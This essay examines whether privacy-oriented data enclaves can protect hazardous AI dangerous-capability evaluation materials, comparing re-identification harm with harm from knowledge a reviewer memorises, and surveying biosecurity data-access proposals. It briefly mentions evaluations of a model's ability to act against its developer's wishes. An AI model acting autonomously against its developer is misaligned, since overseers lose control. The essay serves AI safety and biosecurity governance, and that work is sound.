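# Why data enclaves built for privacy may not fit hazardous AI evaluation content

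## What a data enclave is and what a hazardous evaluation contains

A data enclave is a controlled place, physical or online, where approved researchers may analyse confidential data but not take it away. In Britain it is usually called a "trusted research environment". Statistical offices, health bodies and archives run enclaves because some records are useful for research but too revealing to publish. Removing the names from a file often fails to make it anonymous, since a rare mix of age, town and occupation can point to one person. Enclaves exist mainly to protect the people in these records, called data subjects, from re-identification, which means someone working out which person a supposedly anonymous record describes.

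AI developers and outside testers examine models for dangerous abilities. Their tests are awkward to publish because they can contain information that would help someone cause serious harm. The data enclave is one proposed model for showing such tests to a few outsiders, but whether it is suitable depends on how enclaves work in practice.

### One researcher's path through an enclave

Researchers can access data from the U.S. 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study only through the Virtual Data Enclave of the Social Media Archive (SOMAR). SOMAR belongs to ICPSR, a social-science data consortium at the University of Michigan.

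A researcher applying to SOMAR for enclave data starts by filling in a form. To be the lead researcher, she must have a terminal degree, such as a PhD or a law doctorate, and work at a university or a non-profit research body. She describes her project in at most 250 words, explains in another 250 why she needs these data, and gives evidence that she can handle sensitive data responsibly. She attaches papers from an ethics committee and confirms that she will use the data only for statistics and aggregated reporting, and will not investigate particular people or organisations. She and her institution's legal representative both sign a data use agreement with the University of Michigan.

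Each collaborator who will handle the data applies separately. Colleagues who only read the results outside the enclave need no approval. That exemption makes sense when the results are averages over many users, but would make much less sense if the results themselves were dangerous.

SOMAR estimates that approval typically takes up to six weeks, and building her team's workspace can add ten business days. The training consists of a video of about seven minutes and a quiz that takes one or two minutes. Anyone who gets a question wrong watches the video again.

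She then logs in to a remote desktop, where she can see the data while the files stay inside the enclave. SOMAR cuts off the outside internet and forbids pasting from outside, exporting files, taking screenshots and sharing the screen. She can work in R or Python and run small language models if they work offline and keep none of her data. Staff inspect any code she wants to bring in, which usually takes five to ten business days. Her team pays $371 a month, plus a $1,000 setup fee if it joined after January 1, 2026.

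Some months later she has a table to publish, but she cannot save it straight to her laptop. Under ICPSR's *What are the Guidelines for Disclosure Protection and Output Vetting?*, she first checks the table for anything that could identify someone, and staff make the final check before they release it. Teams should allow at least ten business days for this, according to SOMAR's *FAQ*. This step is called output checking, and its rules are mostly statistical, such as a minimum number of people behind each cell of a table. Once the table passes, she can publish it. By then she may have read thousands of individual records, and no step in the process deals with what she remembers of them.

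Genomic enclaves work in much the same way but have more elaborate export checks. Genomics England, a company owned by the British government, keeps patients' genomes in an online Research Environment. A committee first approves the research proposal, and Genomics England will consider an export only if that approval is at least 30 days old. Files leave through a checkpoint called the Airlock, whose staff settle some requests alone and pass others to a six-person committee, where at least two members must agree. According to Genomics England's *How we process your application to import and export data*, the review should take no more than seven working days unless the reviewers are waiting for an answer from the researcher.

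The reviewers use five tiers of identification risk. Participant ID numbers and raw sequencing data are in the top tier, and reviewers usually reject requests to export them. Programming scripts and notes on methods are in the bottom tier. Genomics England's *Airlock enabling ethical and secure data access in clinical genomics research* explains that past decisions serve as a kind of case law for later requests.

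Genomics England also treats copying data "long hand" as a serious breach, for which it may ban the researcher's whole institution and go to court. The enclave relies on the threat of these penalties because software that blocks downloads can't stop a researcher from copying data by hand.

Some systems control access to data without providing an enclave. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs dbGaP, an archive of genomic studies, where a committee of federal employees judges each request. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) recounts that NIH never built a place to analyse the data there, so approved investigators have to look after it elsewhere. For its later All of Us programme, NIH built a cloud system where users analyse the data. They may not take out records about individuals or any machine-learning model trained on those records. All of Us also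 vets the person and the institution once, whereas dbGaP reviews every request, even a second one from the same investigator.

Enclaves can fail even at protecting private data. UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on about half a million British volunteers, closed its online research platform in April 2026. De-identified participant data from the platform had appeared for sale on a consumer website, in breach of the agreement with the researchers and their institutions, according to UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026). The UK Biobank chief executive's plan, set out in *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026), was to reopen without downloads, then add a manual output check with limited capacity, and have an automated check by early 2027. By mid-November, the platform had passed an outside security review but was still waiting for official approval to reopen, according to Caixin's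 *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The new checks apply to data leaving the platform, which is the right place for them when the problem was a leaked file.

### The Five Safes

Many enclaves organise their rules under the Five Safes, a checklist from the UK's Office for National Statistics. British government guidance on human genomic data, published in July 2026, still focuses on it (Progress Educational Trust, *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations*, 2026). The definitions below follow *Restricted data management* (2023), by Jang, Pienta and colleagues at ICPSR.

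| Element | What it means | What it was designed to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | Users whose credentials the operator has verified | Access by someone who would misuse the records, or mishandle them through ignorance |
| Safe projects | Research with an approved purpose that serves the public | Use of the records to look up particular people |
| Safe settings | A secure room or computer system for the work | Copies of the files getting out, or a passer-by reading the screen |
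| Safe data | Records that the provider has treated to lower the risk of disclosure | A user recognising a data subject in the records |
| Safe outputs | Results that have passed a disclosure review | A published table or chart that exposes a data subject |

The checklist is loose, and operators apply it differently. *Tiered Access to Research Data for Secondary Analysis* (Marcotte, Rush and Ogden-Schuette, 2023) describes ten controls and arranges them in seven tiers, starting with open download. One control blocks internet access so that nobody copies files to an unauthorised place, by accident or otherwise. Another requires a private room so that nobody else glimpses the screen. In the second-strictest tier, a guard watches the researcher, partly to prevent unauthorised notes. In the strictest, researchers never see individual records and receive only approved summaries. According to the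 paper, this last tier would get in the way of legitimate research on most data, which is presumably why enclaves like SOMAR's let researchers see the records.

A typical enclave's rules are designed for honest researchers who may make mistakes. Marcotte and his co-authors consider deliberate rule-breaking relatively rare, and Jang and colleagues attribute most incidents to mistakes and ignorance of the rules. Assuming honesty seems reasonable for survey data, though the UK Biobank sale shows that mistakes are not the only danger. The assumption is less safe for material that could help someone cause mass harm, because a single dishonest user might be enough.

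### The other kind of enclave

A data enclave shows confidential data to a person and limits what she can take away. Computer engineers also use the word "enclave" for a hardware enclave, a protected area of a processor where a program can work on data while keeping them hidden from people, including the computer's owner and operator.

The difference matters because both are discussed as ways to share AI evaluations. Hardware enclaves allow double-blind evaluation, in which the developer does not see the questions and the evaluator does not see the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). An operator could also run a data enclave on top of hardware enclaves. That would protect the files from the cloud company, but the researcher would still be able to read the same content.

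### What a dangerous-capability evaluation produces

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can cause serious harm or help a person cause it. The usual subjects are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to act on its own against its developer's wishes. Some evaluations are exams with set questions and marked answers. In others, testers give the model software tools and a long task, or compare how far people get with and without the model's help.

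Whatever the design, the work leaves behind several kinds of material:

- Questions and tasks, meaning whatever the testers put to the model.
- Answer keys, which give the correct responses, often written by specialists because the answers are hard to find.
- Transcripts, the full record of what the model wrote and did, including failed attempts and any use of tools.
- Grading rules, which tell a marker what earns credit. For a long task they may list the steps that matter and the errors that would ruin the attempt.
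- Threat models, which are accounts of who might cause a given harm, by what route, and where an AI model could make it easier.
- Scores, from a single percentage to a breakdown by topic or by stage of a task.

Hazardous evaluation content is any part of an evaluation's materials that could help someone cause serious harm. Much of the material may be harmless. A question can be textbook science even when its answer is not, and a transcript in which the model refuses every request may contain nothing that would help anyone cause harm.

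Outsiders want to see the material because a score alone is weak evidence. Suppose a developer reports that its model did badly on a test of weapons knowledge and is therefore safe to release. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may have refused to answer and the graders counted each refusal as a failure. The testers may have used poor prompts, or the answer key may be wrong. The questions may also have little to do with what a real attacker would need, in which case even an accurate score would not show that the model is safe. To tell these cases apart, a reviewer needs the transcripts, the answer key and the threat model, which are often what a developer least wants to hand over.

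Danger is only one reason to withhold evaluation materials. If test questions reach the public internet, they can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well from memory, and the test is spoiled. Developers also have trade secrets in their testing methods. An ordinary data enclave should handle both problems fairly well, and more easily than hazardous content, because the damage comes mostly from copies. One reviewer who remembers a few questions does not spoil a test.

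### Information hazards and knowledge hazards

The standard vocabulary for this comes from *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper catalogues such risks but does not try to assess how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of openness, so calling something an information hazard does not settle whether to withhold it.

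Three of Bostrom's hazard types apply directly to evaluations. A data hazard lies in specific details, and his examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An answer key with exact technical values would be a data hazard. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, which can be dangerous without the details if a capable person could work them out. Bostrom adds that just showing that something is possible can encourage others to try it. A threat model could be an idea hazard even if it described a route to harm in two sentences with no technical detail.

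The third type, the attention hazard, is easier to overlook. Someone who wants to do harm faces a huge number of possible methods, most of them poor, and anything that points to the promising ones saves a long search. Bostrom notes that this holds even when the information is already public. A breakdown of scores could point to promising methods by showing where a model gives the most help, even if it contained no answers. Secrecy can also draw attention, since an adversary who notices an effort to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable.

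Bostrom's definition of an information hazard also covers privacy. A leaked medical record is true information that can harm someone, and he lists patient anonymity among the accepted reasons for keeping people ignorant. The term therefore does not distinguish the problem that enclaves were built for from the one that evaluations pose. The narrower term "knowledge hazard", which is not one of Bostrom's types, does. It means an information hazard that can cause harm through what a person learns and can later use or pass on. The first people exposed to it are the readers, meaning those authorised to see hazardous evaluation content in readable form.

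Existing rules for sensitive data were written mostly with privacy in mind. Even in genomics, where one might expect some overlap, the National Academies observe that NIH's data-sharing policies mainly address human privacy, not the biosafety problems that could come from sharing bacterial or viral data. Anyone who puts hazardous evaluation content into a data enclave is therefore using controls designed to protect privacy. Some of those controls may carry over, but it is not obvious which ones still work when the danger is what a reader learns.

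## How harm from exposed identities differs from harm from learned knowledge

Before choosing controls, the designer of an enclave should write down what harm the controls must prevent, who would suffer it, who would cause it and how, and what that person would have to take out of the enclave.

The US National Center for Health Statistics offers survey files to the public, and its main concern is that someone could use them to identify the people in them. Its *Data User Agreement* allows only statistical work with the files. Users may not try to learn who anyone in them is, link them with data that identify people, or study methods of re-identification. Anyone who wilfully discloses identifying information to a person with no right to it faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both.

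A fictional case illustrates harm from learned knowledge. A developer has tested whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon and has concluded that the model is safe to release. A university team wants to check that conclusion. The developer holds a set of materials, called the example package here: the test questions, an answer key written by specialists, the transcripts, the grading rules, a threat model and a breakdown of scores by topic.

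| | Health survey | Example package |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers the harm | A person whom a record describes | Members of the public, who appear in none of the files |
| Who causes it | An analyst, someone she tells, or someone who gets a copy of the file | A reader, someone she tells, or someone who gets the content from her by theft or pressure |
| By what act | Linking a record to a person, then exposing or exploiting what it reveals | Using what the content teaches to prepare an attack |
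| What must leave the enclave | Some part of a record, with enough detail to put a name to it | An understanding of the dangerous part, on paper or in someone's head |

In the health survey, a row that gives a woman's age, income and diagnosis does her no harm as long as nobody knows the row is hers. Marcotte and colleagues hold that research data exist only for calculating summary measures, such as averages and regression coefficients. An economist studying the relationship between diabetes and income across ten thousand people does not need to know who any of them are.

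The example package is not missing any such link. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) defines an "information hazard of concern" as information that someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to threaten public health, crops, animals, the environment or national security. As with any idea hazard, a wrongdoer may not need the details to cause harm.

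Harm can also come through a reader who does nothing wrong. Bostrom describes a "knowing-too-much hazard", in which having certain information makes someone a target. An honest member of the university team could attract spies or blackmailers because she has read the answer key.

A biologist who checks whether the specialists' answers are right may have no way to do her job without reading the hazardous content. She has to know the right answers, and those are what an attacker would want.

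### The argument in steps

1. Most enclaves let an approved person read the material. Their controls stop her from taking files away and filter the results she publishes.
2. Privacy harm, in the usual case, needs a link between a record and a person.
3. An analyst can finish her research without making that link.
4. An enclave can therefore forbid the link, and remove many of the details that would allow it, while the research goes on.
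5. Knowledge harm needs someone who understands the dangerous content well enough to use it or pass it on.
6. A reader who checks a hazardous evaluation often has to understand that same content.
7. An enclave therefore can't keep the understanding from her without also preventing the check.

An enclave can therefore work as designed, with no file leaving and every output checked, and still give readers the knowledge to cause the harm or help someone else cause it.

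Step 6, the claim that checking requires understanding, is the easiest to dispute, and it holds for only part of the example package. A reviewer can find out how the graders treated refusals without reading anything useful to an attacker. A statistician can test whether the sample of questions was large enough without seeing an answer. But the biologist with the answer key has to understand the hazardous material, as does anyone judging whether the threat model is realistic. How far the argument applies also depends on how much of that material a reader could remember.

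One can also object that understanding is not enough to do harm. In the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), the record of a workshop, Lynda Stuart of the Fund for Science and Technology points out that biological designs on a computer are only hypotheses. In her view, they become a concern as biological agents when someone transfers them into the physical world. An attacker who knew the answer key would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and the authorities might stop him at any of those points. These obstacles lower the risk from any one reader of biological content, perhaps by a lot. The objection is weaker for cyberattacks, where a transcript may contain something close to a finished tool.

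### Comparing the two harms

The organisation that collected a dataset can usually list the people a privacy breach would put at risk. It can ask for their consent, an ethics committee can consider their interests, and someone can warn them after a leak. Nobody can list in advance the victims of an attack that uses leaked evaluation content. They have not agreed to the risk and may live in a country where nobody has heard of the evaluation. Privacy breaches can also be large, as the sale of UK Biobank data showed, but they can only expose people whose records are in the dataset.

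Adding readers also affects the two harms differently. Another analyst adds some privacy risk, mostly if she is careless or happens to know people in the data. A researcher in Michigan who reads survey records from rural Portugal will probably recognise nobody. What a reader learns from an answer key doesn't depend on whom she knows. Each new reader might misuse the content, let it slip or have it stolen from her, so every approval raises the chance of at least one leak, though by less if the reader is a specialist who already knew the content.

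Harm from an exposed identity is easier to contain than harm from learned knowledge, at least in the early stages. Under ICPSR's *Restricted Data Use Agreement* (2018), an analyst who discovers someone's identity must make no use of it, tell nobody else and report it to ICPSR within five business days. She must then safeguard or destroy the identifying information, as ICPSR requests. If she complies, the data subject will probably never suffer any harm, and ICPSR can alter the file so that other analysts don't make the same discovery. Once a whole file has escaped, privacy harm is also hard to contain, because nobody can recall the copies and a person can't change her genome.

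After someone reads hazardous content, the operator can close her account and shred her notes, but she will still know what she read. Changing the package afterwards protects only against later readers. Sometimes a defender can make the knowledge obsolete, as when a software company fixes the flaw that a leaked transcript describes, but biological threats seldom have so quick a remedy.

The largest difference is how well the useful part can be separated from the dangerous part. In privacy, there is good evidence that this can be done with only a modest loss of usefulness. *Spontaneous recognition* (Ritchie 2017) discusses the Community Innovation Survey, which asks European businesses about their research and new products. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, used to protect the research file by micro-aggregating all the continuous variables in every record, which replaced each firm's true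 figures with averages over similar firms. The general impression was that the result suited teaching better than research.

A team that reviewed the method for Eurostat in 2013 instead put identifying features such as industry into broad categories and micro-aggregated only one variable, turnover, in fewer than 1% of records. This gave firms less protection in the data itself, and the team relied on rules for users to provide the rest. When the team ran the same regressions on the new file and on the detailed data in Eurostat's secure centre, the results were almost identical.

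Even the strictest privacy systems, which show analysts no records, can work because analysts want a summary. Marcotte and colleagues give the example of LISSY, at the Cross-National Data Center in Luxembourg, where analysts request a regression or a table and get back only the vetted result.

There is no obvious way to blur an answer key like this. Answers vague enough to be harmless are probably too vague to show whether the marking was right. At the National Academies workshop, Stuart described a similar problem with releasing a biological AI model but holding back some of its data. The model would be less useful for developing countermeasures, and a determined attacker could retrain it on other data.

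Workshop participants also revisited a dispute from the early 2010s, when researchers identified mutations that could let dangerous bird flu viruses spread through the air between mammals. Critics feared that publishing the findings would show attackers how to make such viruses. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told the workshop that restrictions have drawbacks too. She attributed gaps in scientists' knowledge of the H5N1 virus now circulating in animals partly to the difficulty of doing such research. She said that sharing findings only with people who have legitimate purposes would be ideal but is extremely difficult in practice.

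Scientific journals already treat the two problems separately. Valda Vinson of *Science* said that when data raise privacy concerns, authors may need to anonymise them or withhold locations, a remedy editors also use for endangered species. For biosecurity, she said, "We don't really have a good general solution," and editors usually decide case by case after consulting experts.

### Analysts remember things too

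The strongest objection to this argument is that privacy enclaves have always had to deal with what analysts remember. An analyst reading records may realise, without trying, that one of them describes her neighbour or a famous singer, which statisticians call spontaneous recognition. She can remember who it was after she leaves, even if she takes no files with her.

Ritchie found that almost every manual on protecting statistical data mentions accidental recognition, but usually as a teaching example of why unusual records are risky, before moving on to deliberate attackers. The standard remedy is to disguise or remove the records of people with rare combinations of characteristics. In Dutch census files for public use, for example, at least 1,000 people share any combination of three characteristics. Enclaves for approved researchers keep much more detail, and Ritchie argues that anyone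 who runs one has implicitly accepted that recognition will sometimes happen.

He doesn't think statistical methods could prevent recognition, because it depends on what an analyst happens to know, which nobody can predict. Wages don't normally identify someone unless they are extreme, but an analyst might notice a promotion in the wage data and connect it with an employee she knows.

Ritchie's solution is to govern what an analyst does after she recognises someone in the data. Recognition alone breaks no rule, because she had lawful access to the record. She almost certainly breaches her access terms if she starts cross-checking to confirm her guess, and probably does if she mentions it to a colleague. Telling the data provider ought to be welcome, but Ritchie has come across facilities that punish it. He suggests that trainers tell researchers that "we can't stop your brain making links",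 and then warn them never to confirm or discuss a suspicion.

Enclave rules mostly follow this pattern. Under the All of Us Research Program's *Data User Code of Conduct*, a researcher who unintentionally re-identifies a participant may not use or disclose the information or contact the person, and must notify the programme immediately. An older pledge for the National Center for Health Statistics' Research Data Center required visitors to keep any accidentally revealed identity in the strictest confidence and to tell staff at once.

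UK LLC, a British enclave for long-running population studies, comes closest to regulating what researchers remember. Its *Rules for researchers* require output checking before a researcher takes out even a single number that she could easily remember. The rule guides honest researchers, but it can't prevent someone from remembering the number and leaving with it unchecked.

Enclave operators know that researchers remember what they see, and their main safeguard is to make researchers promise. For privacy this seems reasonable. An economist who recognises her dentist in the data can put the fact aside, because she never needed it for her regression. She may also have the wrong person, since, as Ritchie points out, an analyst can easily mistake the only such person in a sample for the only such person in the population. Experience is also reassuring, because the detailed innovation data had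 been available to researchers for years and the team that reviewed them found no evidence that anyone was interested in identifying the firms.

The biologist checking the answer key should also promise not to repeat the answers or use them to hurt anyone. ICPSR's analysts promise to make no use of an identity they discover, but she can't promise that about the answers because her task is to use them. The answers she remembers are also likely to be correct, since specialists wrote the key and she has just checked it. And there is no long record of people reading such material from which to judge how often they break their promises.

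Both the economist and the biologist go home remembering something they should keep to themselves. What the biologist remembers may be worse, but that is a difference of degree. The two cases differ in kind because only the biologist's work depends on the dangerous knowledge.

Some data doesn't fit clearly into either category. Marcotte and colleagues cite video as an example of data that belongs in an enclave, because it almost always carries a high risk of disclosure. A researcher who studies how parents talk to toddlers may have to look at their faces, but she doesn't need to know who they are. For each item, a designer can ask whether the researcher could do her job while ignoring the dangerous part. If she could, the privacy approach of reporting and silence may be enough.

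Ritchie wrote his paper because agencies were using spontaneous recognition as an excuse to withhold data. Nobody can prove that recognition will never happen, so for an agency that would rather not share, it is "an unbeatable hand". An AI developer with commercial reasons for secrecy could misuse the memory argument in the same way, by pointing out that any reviewer might remember something. A developer that wants to withhold an item should therefore have to name the type of harm in writing and explain how a reader's knowledge of the item would contribute to it. If it can't, it probably has another reason for not sharing.

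### Findings that harm a whole group

A second objection is that some privacy harms can occur without a link to an individual. The All of Us Research Program's *Policy on Stigmatizing Research* covers research that could promote discrimination against a group of people or lower its standing. The programme recognises that findings can create stigma even when the researcher didn't intend it, and it considers eliminating such research completely "likely impossible".

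The policy has real cases behind it. According to *NIH Marshalling Data Defenses for All of Us Project*, Native American communities distrust genetic research partly because earlier studies used their data for purposes the consent forms had not covered, including reporting levels of alcoholism. When the article appeared, All of Us had suspended enrolment of indigenous people while it tried to settle these and other issues. The Behavior Genetics Association's *BGA Statement Against the Misuse of Behavioral Genetics Research* (2025) acknowledges a longer history of academics and others using the field's methods and results to support eugenics and scientific racism.

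Rules against revealing identities protect a group only when its identity is secret. ICPSR's agreement protects some groups in this way, because its definition of a "private person" includes communities, tribes and sovereign nations. But it would do little for a tribe already widely known to be the subject of the study. In that case the finding itself causes the harm, and the finding is also what the researcher came to learn. This is close to the biologist's situation, and it means that the claim in step 2, that privacy harm needs a link to a person, is true only in the usual case.

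A stigmatising result generally does its damage when people circulate it and act on it. If one analyst knows the alcoholism rate of a tribe and never publishes it, the tribe is hardly worse off, so publication is a sensible point for a control. An answer key could contribute to a disaster after reaching one capable person, even if no one publishes it. Much of the harm to groups also comes from distortion, which public correction can do some good against. For example, the Behavior Genetics Association regards attempts to use its field to justify claims of genetic differences in behaviour between racial groups as scientifically invalid. Such correction does nothing to stop an attacker whose information is accurate.

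The usual privacy controls can also fail to prevent harm to a group. All of Us forbids researchers to publish statistics on fewer than 20 participants without special permission, but a table on drinking in a community of five thousand could easily comply with that rule. The programme has therefore kept the power to demand changes to a project, or to end it, if the work has significant potential to harm a group. To use that power, its staff have to consider what the findings would mean to readers.

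## Sorting evaluation material by what a reader could remember

An enclave that stops readers from copying files protects material too large to memorise, but gives far less protection to a page that a reader can learn in an hour. An evaluation may contain both, so its designer should sort the contents item by item before choosing controls.

Suppose the example package has these contents, with sizes that keep the arithmetic simple:

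- 300 test questions, each about 600 characters long including its answer and grading rule.
- 2,000 transcripts of about 20,000 characters each.
- A threat model of two pages, or about 6,000 characters.
- A table of 500,000 biological measurements, which the developer needed because one test asked the model to predict laboratory results. Each record holds about 1,000 bits of information.
- The model's scores on 20 topics.

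A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely.

### How much a reader could learn in forty hours

In 1986 Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research estimated how fast people store information in long-term memory. Merkle (1988) explains in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* that Landauer treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future and measured how much information came out. He used experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the experiments also tested people who had never seen the material, to measure how many answers people could guess. Landauer used the difference between the two groups' scores to calculate how many bits people had remembered, then divided that by their study time. The result was close to two bits a second for every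 kind of material.

Forty hours is 144,000 seconds, so at Landauer's rate of two bits per second, a reader could learn 288,000 bits in a working week. The package's text can also be measured in bits. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) points out that English carries only about one bit per character, because the next letter is usually easy to guess.

| Item | Size in bits | Time to learn all of it | Share a reader could learn in 40 hours |
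|---|---|---|---|
| Biological measurements | 500,000,000 | 69,000 hours | 0.06% |
| Transcripts | 40,000,000 | 5,600 hours | 0.7% |
| Questions and answers | 180,000 | 25 hours | All |
| Threat model | 6,000 | 50 minutes | All |
| Scores | About 140 | Just over a minute | All |

Learning the whole table of measurements would take more than thirty years of full-time work. Learning the questions and answers would take 25 hours, or five minutes each. A specialist might well need five minutes to check an answer properly, so she could learn much of the key just by doing her job. Zheng and Meister put the speed of reading English at 28 to 45 bits a second, so she could skim all 300 questions in under two hours, but at Landauer's rate she would remember only about a twentieth of them.

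Merkle thinks this estimate is probably accurate only to within an order of magnitude. If people learn ten times more slowly, forty hours is still enough to learn the whole threat model, but only about 48 of the 300 questions. If they learn ten times faster, a reader could still remember less than 1% of the measurements and about 7% of the transcripts. At either rate, a reader could remember the whole threat model but not the full table. Whether they could remember the question set is less certain, especially if the answers contain many exact figures, which are harder to predict than ordinary prose and so carry more bits per character.

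An exceptional memory would make little difference. Zheng and Meister cite a record holder who studied binary digits for five minutes and correctly recalled 1,467 of them, a rate of about 5 bits a second. Another contestant memorised the order of a pack of cards in under 13 seconds, at about 18 bits a second. Even someone who could keep up the card rate for forty hours would learn only about 0.5% of the table. Zheng and Meister also consider the evidence for photographic memory weak, partly because anyone who had one would win these contests.

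### What the estimate leaves out

A reader can have room in memory for a text without being able to recite it. Many of the tests that Landauer analysed used true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, which people can often answer from a vague memory. A reader who has learned 180,000 bits may recognise every answer in the key but be unable to write most of them out. She will tend to remember the gist and forget the exact figures. That offers some protection for an answer that is useless with one number wrong, but almost none for a threat model, because its gist is the dangerous part.

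Forgetting also does little to stop a dishonest reader, who can write down at home each evening what she learned that day. At Landauer's rate, she could take home at most 57,600 bits from eight hours in the enclave, nearly ten times the length of the threat model. Several readers could also divide the material between them, but even ten colluding for a week would cover only about 0.6% of the measurements.

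The estimate's biggest weakness is that it measures the size of the whole file instead of the dangerous part. If the model refused or failed in 1,990 of 2,000 transcripts and gave real help in ten, nobody could memorise the full set, but a reader could learn one of those ten in full in less than three hours. The help itself might take up a paragraph.

The table of measurements could have the same problem. If the danger is that someone could train an AI model on all 500,000 records, a reader's memory hardly matters. But a few extreme records might be dangerous on their own, and an analyst could find them by sorting the table with one line of code. The top twenty records would come to 20,000 bits, which would also take less than three hours to memorize. So the designer can treat the table as safe from memorization only if no small group of records would help an attacker, or if analysts can't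 look at individual records.

For each item, the designer should ask a specialist to find the smallest part that would help someone cause serious harm and estimate its size. In the example package, the specialist might mark thirty of the answers, passages from ten transcripts and two sentences of the threat model. The scores also need review, because a list of 20 topics is short enough to remember and could be an attention hazard. Everything the specialist marks is small enough to remember, so banning copying gives very little protection. The unmarked questions and transcripts may need only ordinary protection against leaks, and the table can go into a data enclave if it passes the test above.

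The specialist's judgement is the weak point because it depends on what she can imagine an attacker doing. A fragment that looks harmless alone may be useful when combined with something already public. A second specialist working separately would probably catch some of the mistakes.

### The case for putting hazardous data in enclaves

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose using data enclaves for biosecurity as well as privacy. They want to restrict access to a narrow set of newly created pathogen data because they fear someone could use it to train an AI model that helps design pathogens with greater pandemic potential. They sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) by what an AI system could learn from the data, and suggest stricter controls at each higher level.

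| Level | What an AI system could learn from the data | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing on the list below; most biological data belong here | No restrictions, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes all animals and plants | Managed access, audit logs, rate limits and checks for unusual behaviour |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, persist in the environment or escape detection | The above, plus accredited users, hardware keys and watermarks |
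| BDL-3 | How viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | The above, plus approval of each use, a data enclave, confidential computing and decoy records |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than the known natural forms | The above, plus screening of users in advance and facial recognition |

The evidence that data matter this much comes mostly from two AI models. The developers of ESM3, a protein-generating model, left viral proteins out of its training data, and it did noticeably worse on tests about viruses. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, and it predicted the fitness of human-infecting viruses poorly. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors later trained Evo 2 further on human-infecting viruses. It got better at predicting viral sequences that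 were not in the extra training data and which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

These results suggest that withholding data can weaken a model, and that someone who gets the data later can restore at least some of the lost ability. Both points favour controlling the data, though Bloomfield and colleagues call the evidence early. They also base their upper levels on the assumption that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are especially useful for training. They acknowledge that several models predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if models can generalise well enough from such data.

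A data enclave would hold the data at the two highest levels, and approved users would send their code there. Bloomfield and colleagues say the practices of health enclaves such as OpenSAFELY in England "map cleanly" onto biosecurity rules for biological training data.

This argument is mostly convincing for bulk training data. A researcher can train a model on half a million records without reading any of them, and could remember very few if she did read them. The model learns from all the records, but the enclave can keep the model inside. Bloomfield and colleagues would bar users from exporting the raw weights of models trained on high-hazard data.

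The same approach would suit the table of measurements in the example package, but not the threat model, because a reviewer has to read that rather than run code on it. After 50 minutes she could know it well. Bloomfield and colleagues wrote about training data and don't claim that enclaves would suit short documents, so a developer who cites them to justify an enclave for its threat models would be applying their argument to material it doesn't cover.

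Bloomfield and colleagues also have doubts about confidential computing, which processes data inside hardware enclaves. They call using it to keep data durably masked during research "an unsolved problem" and think it may prove impossible. If so, some researchers will see some records, and the designer must again ask whether a few records could be dangerous. Enclaves for training large models are also expensive because they need a great deal of secure computing power. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply.

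Their plan for classifying data would also be useful for evaluations. A lead researcher would propose a level before collecting any data, and a committee would review the proposal by a guaranteed deadline. Researchers could appeal to an independent body. An AI developer could similarly classify its evaluation materials while writing them and have outsiders review its choices. This would make it harder for the developer to call an embarrassing result hazardous after the fact.

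Bloomfield and colleagues also want rules that leave little room for local judgement. They criticise older American policies for asking scientists what they "reasonably anticipated" from an experiment, although their own definitions of the levels use the same phrase. They expect a new expert board to work out more objective definitions. Sorting evaluation material by what a reader could remember also requires judgement, because only a specialist can tell which passages are dangerous, even though anyone can count their characters.

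### What remembered text is worth without practical skill

Sorting by memory assumes that an attacker could use what a reader remembers. There is a long-standing reason to doubt this in biology, where much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills and judgement that people have but find hard to write down or teach. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs gives the example of a written protocol used in a new place. The pH of the water, the equipment, the chemicals and the local expertise may differ, so the user has to adapt the instructions. On this view, an answer leaked from an enclave is much less useful to an attacker than to the expert who wrote it.

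*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), by Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argues that people overrate this protection and objects to treating every kind of tacit knowledge as one barrier. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and to follow a whole protocol in weeks to months. They estimate that adapting a protocol to local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They contend that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, which are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences in 2022.

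Jia and colleagues draw largely on their own combined laboratory experience of about sixty years. The number of graduates shows that many people have basic skills, but not that those skills are enough to make a weapon. That second claim matters most here and is the hardest to test safely.

The closest study to a direct test used harmless stand-ins. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the leading AI models of the time as well as the internet, and the other 76 to have only the internet. Participants received safety training, but nobody taught them laboratory techniques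 or told them which materials to use.

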